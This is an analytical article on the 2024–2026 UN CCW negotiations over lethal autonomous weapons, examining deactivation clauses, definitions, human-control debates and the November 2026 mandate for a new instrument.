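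### What "and/or" leaves open

States have been discussing international rules through the CCW, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting the "elements of an instrument".

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, says states should ensure that people can deactivate lethal autonomous weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons incorporate self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. A drone with either safeguard, or both, would comply.

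| What the drone has | Can an operator stop it while the link works? | Will it stop by itself if the enemy jams the link? |
|---|---|---|
| A deactivation command only | Yes | No |
| A self-destruct timer only | No | Yes, when the time runs out |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Operators could not control the first drone under jamming, which is when they are most likely to need to stop it. The second could fly into an ambulance convoy while its operator watched, unable to intervene. A plain "and" would have required both protections, but it would also have forced designers to build a destructive or disabling mechanism into weapons such as air-defence batteries, where a false stop could kill many people. A better rule might require a deactivation command for every weapon and an automatic mechanism only for weapons that can move out of reach.

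The word "self-deactivation" creates another gap, because under mine law a mine can meet that term just by running out of battery. A one-way drone that runs out of fuel and crashes might also qualify, even if its designers added no deactivation feature and its warhead could still be live. The draft also set no reliability standard, unlike the rules on scattered mines, and "timely" could mean seconds for a gun and an hour for a slow boat.

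The clause said only "should", and nothing in the draft was agreed until everything was. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September 2026, one day before the group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. During that last week, Pakistan still listed the ability to deactivate a weapon as a measure of human control. But states rewrote much of the surrounding text, and accounts of the changes focus on other clauses. The December wording therefore shows only what states had provisionally accepted, and the adopted text may differ.

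### What states agreed in September

The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. Shortly before adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters, according to the United Nations transcript. The air base's battery would therefore probably count, because it can shoot down a crewed aircraft even though its purpose is to stop missiles.

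The chair also explained that by a "specific group of targets" the report means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A whole category of targets does not count, so a weapon that picks targets from one still falls within the definition. The American directive draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

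The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that "operating together" is looser than the earlier phrase "functionally integrated", though the chair thought the two meant the same. On Sari's reading, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack. This could complicate any duty to deactivate. If ten batteries share one radar, switching it off might stop a faulty battery but would also deprive the other nine of radar data.

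States also removed several safeguards in the last week. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, compared the final report with the June 2026 draft. States had dropped a ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, and a clause on reviewing modifications to existing weapons. They had also removed the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable".

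Israel objected to the ban because, in its view, the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, not an ability to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another clause already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and only restated existing law.

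The American argument is logically sound, but a specific rule can still be useful because a commander can more easily check whether anyone can limit a drone's effects than whether its use complies with all of humanitarian law. The limit on engagements would have been even more useful. Norway pointed out that requiring new authorisation after a set number of attacks is a practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. This limit also works without a communications link, because a jammed drone can count its own attacks.

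### Can anyone control an air-defence battery throughout a raid?

The hardest argument was about how long people must keep control. In one afternoon's debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), states responded to an Irish proposal. It would require humans to judge whether using the weapon complied with the law, and to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation.

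Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control. It gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person would not have the mental capacity to intervene meaningfully. It also argued that constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy.

The objection is strong for the fastest missiles, which give the air base's crew only a few seconds to react, but weak for slow drones, which give them minutes. Singapore's example also concerns whether a crew can assess each shot. A crew that can't may still be able to hold fire between waves of missiles or after seeing that a friendly aircraft has been hit, and an owner needs that kind of ability when a weapon malfunctions.

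Norway defended the proposal by arguing, roughly, that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point, though they need not steer it all the time. It worried that a rival wording might treat a single decision before activation as enough. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care, which may mean reassessing an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan similarly objected that a commander could satisfy the text by diligently predicting that a weapon would comply with the law, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

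Israel wanted to exclude any suggestion of continuous supervision. It argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. It also wanted the control measures to be optional and used where appropriate. Making a measure optional is reasonable when it suits only some weapons. But if every measure is optional, a state could choose only the ones it already uses, and a weapon with no working stop mechanism might still be allowed.

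The ICRC took a position between these two. It said humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can control the effects partly by limiting the weapon's targets, duration and area before launch. The ICRC insisted on all of these measures as a minimum, though the details can vary.

Controlling a weapon's effects is a better standard than controlling the machine, because a crew can meet it without watching every second. The standard can still be demanding. A battery that fires only at objects on a ballistic path, in airspace closed to civilian flights, might meet it in automatic mode. If airliners began to use that airspace, the same settings might no longer meet the standard, and the crew would have to change the battery's mode or stop it.

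States also disagreed over word order. The draft had required "human judgement and control", and the final report requires "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the new order because the old one could suggest continuous control. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that may be needed. For instance, a limit in a drone's software works when no person is in contact with the drone. Pakistan replied that omitting "human" before "control" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Someone still has to set the software limit and check that it works, so the wording would matter most if states came to treat the limit as a substitute for those people.

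### How much the September report binds anyone

Türkiye gave the most restrictive interpretation just before adoption. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that the word "must" only reflects duties each state already has. As it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it did not accept that the text describes customary law. It also said that the references to control and judgement don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

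This was one state's reading, but its main point is hard to refute. The report formulates elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. The chair presented the report the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. The report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. An owner who ignored the elements would therefore break the law only where they repeat a rule that already binds them.

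Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was sufficient to launch negotiations.

### The compromise of 21 November 2026

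In October, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a mandate for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a "draft protocol". A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold also reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on 29 October, and he treats the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. By the middle of the November review conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

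The conference ended on 21 November, past its deadline, with an agreement to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, conference president Julien Thöni says that some countries rejected the word "negotiate". He expects the process to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a non-binding political document.

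JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions because humanitarian law already applies in full, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Israel likewise considers existing law sufficient. According to AFP, countries that have the technology are reluctant to accept limits.

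Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law leaves too much to interpretation. Austria fears that many different national approaches will undermine the law, and argued that another round of discussion without a clear goal would not resolve the remaining disputes. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology.

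Humanitarian law applies to these weapons without a new treaty, as the opponents argue, but it has few rules on stopping a weapon. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel certain attacks, but it sets no standard for how quickly or reliably a stop mechanism must work, and states disagree about whether a weapon needs one. A treaty can fill such a gap with percentages and deadlines, as the rules on scattered mines do.

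Those rules also show that requiring consensus can weaken an agreement. The CCW's parties agreed on them in 1996, but many governments found them too weak and negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route if the talks fail. They would probably get stronger rules on deactivation, but those rules would not bind some of the states most likely to use the weapons.
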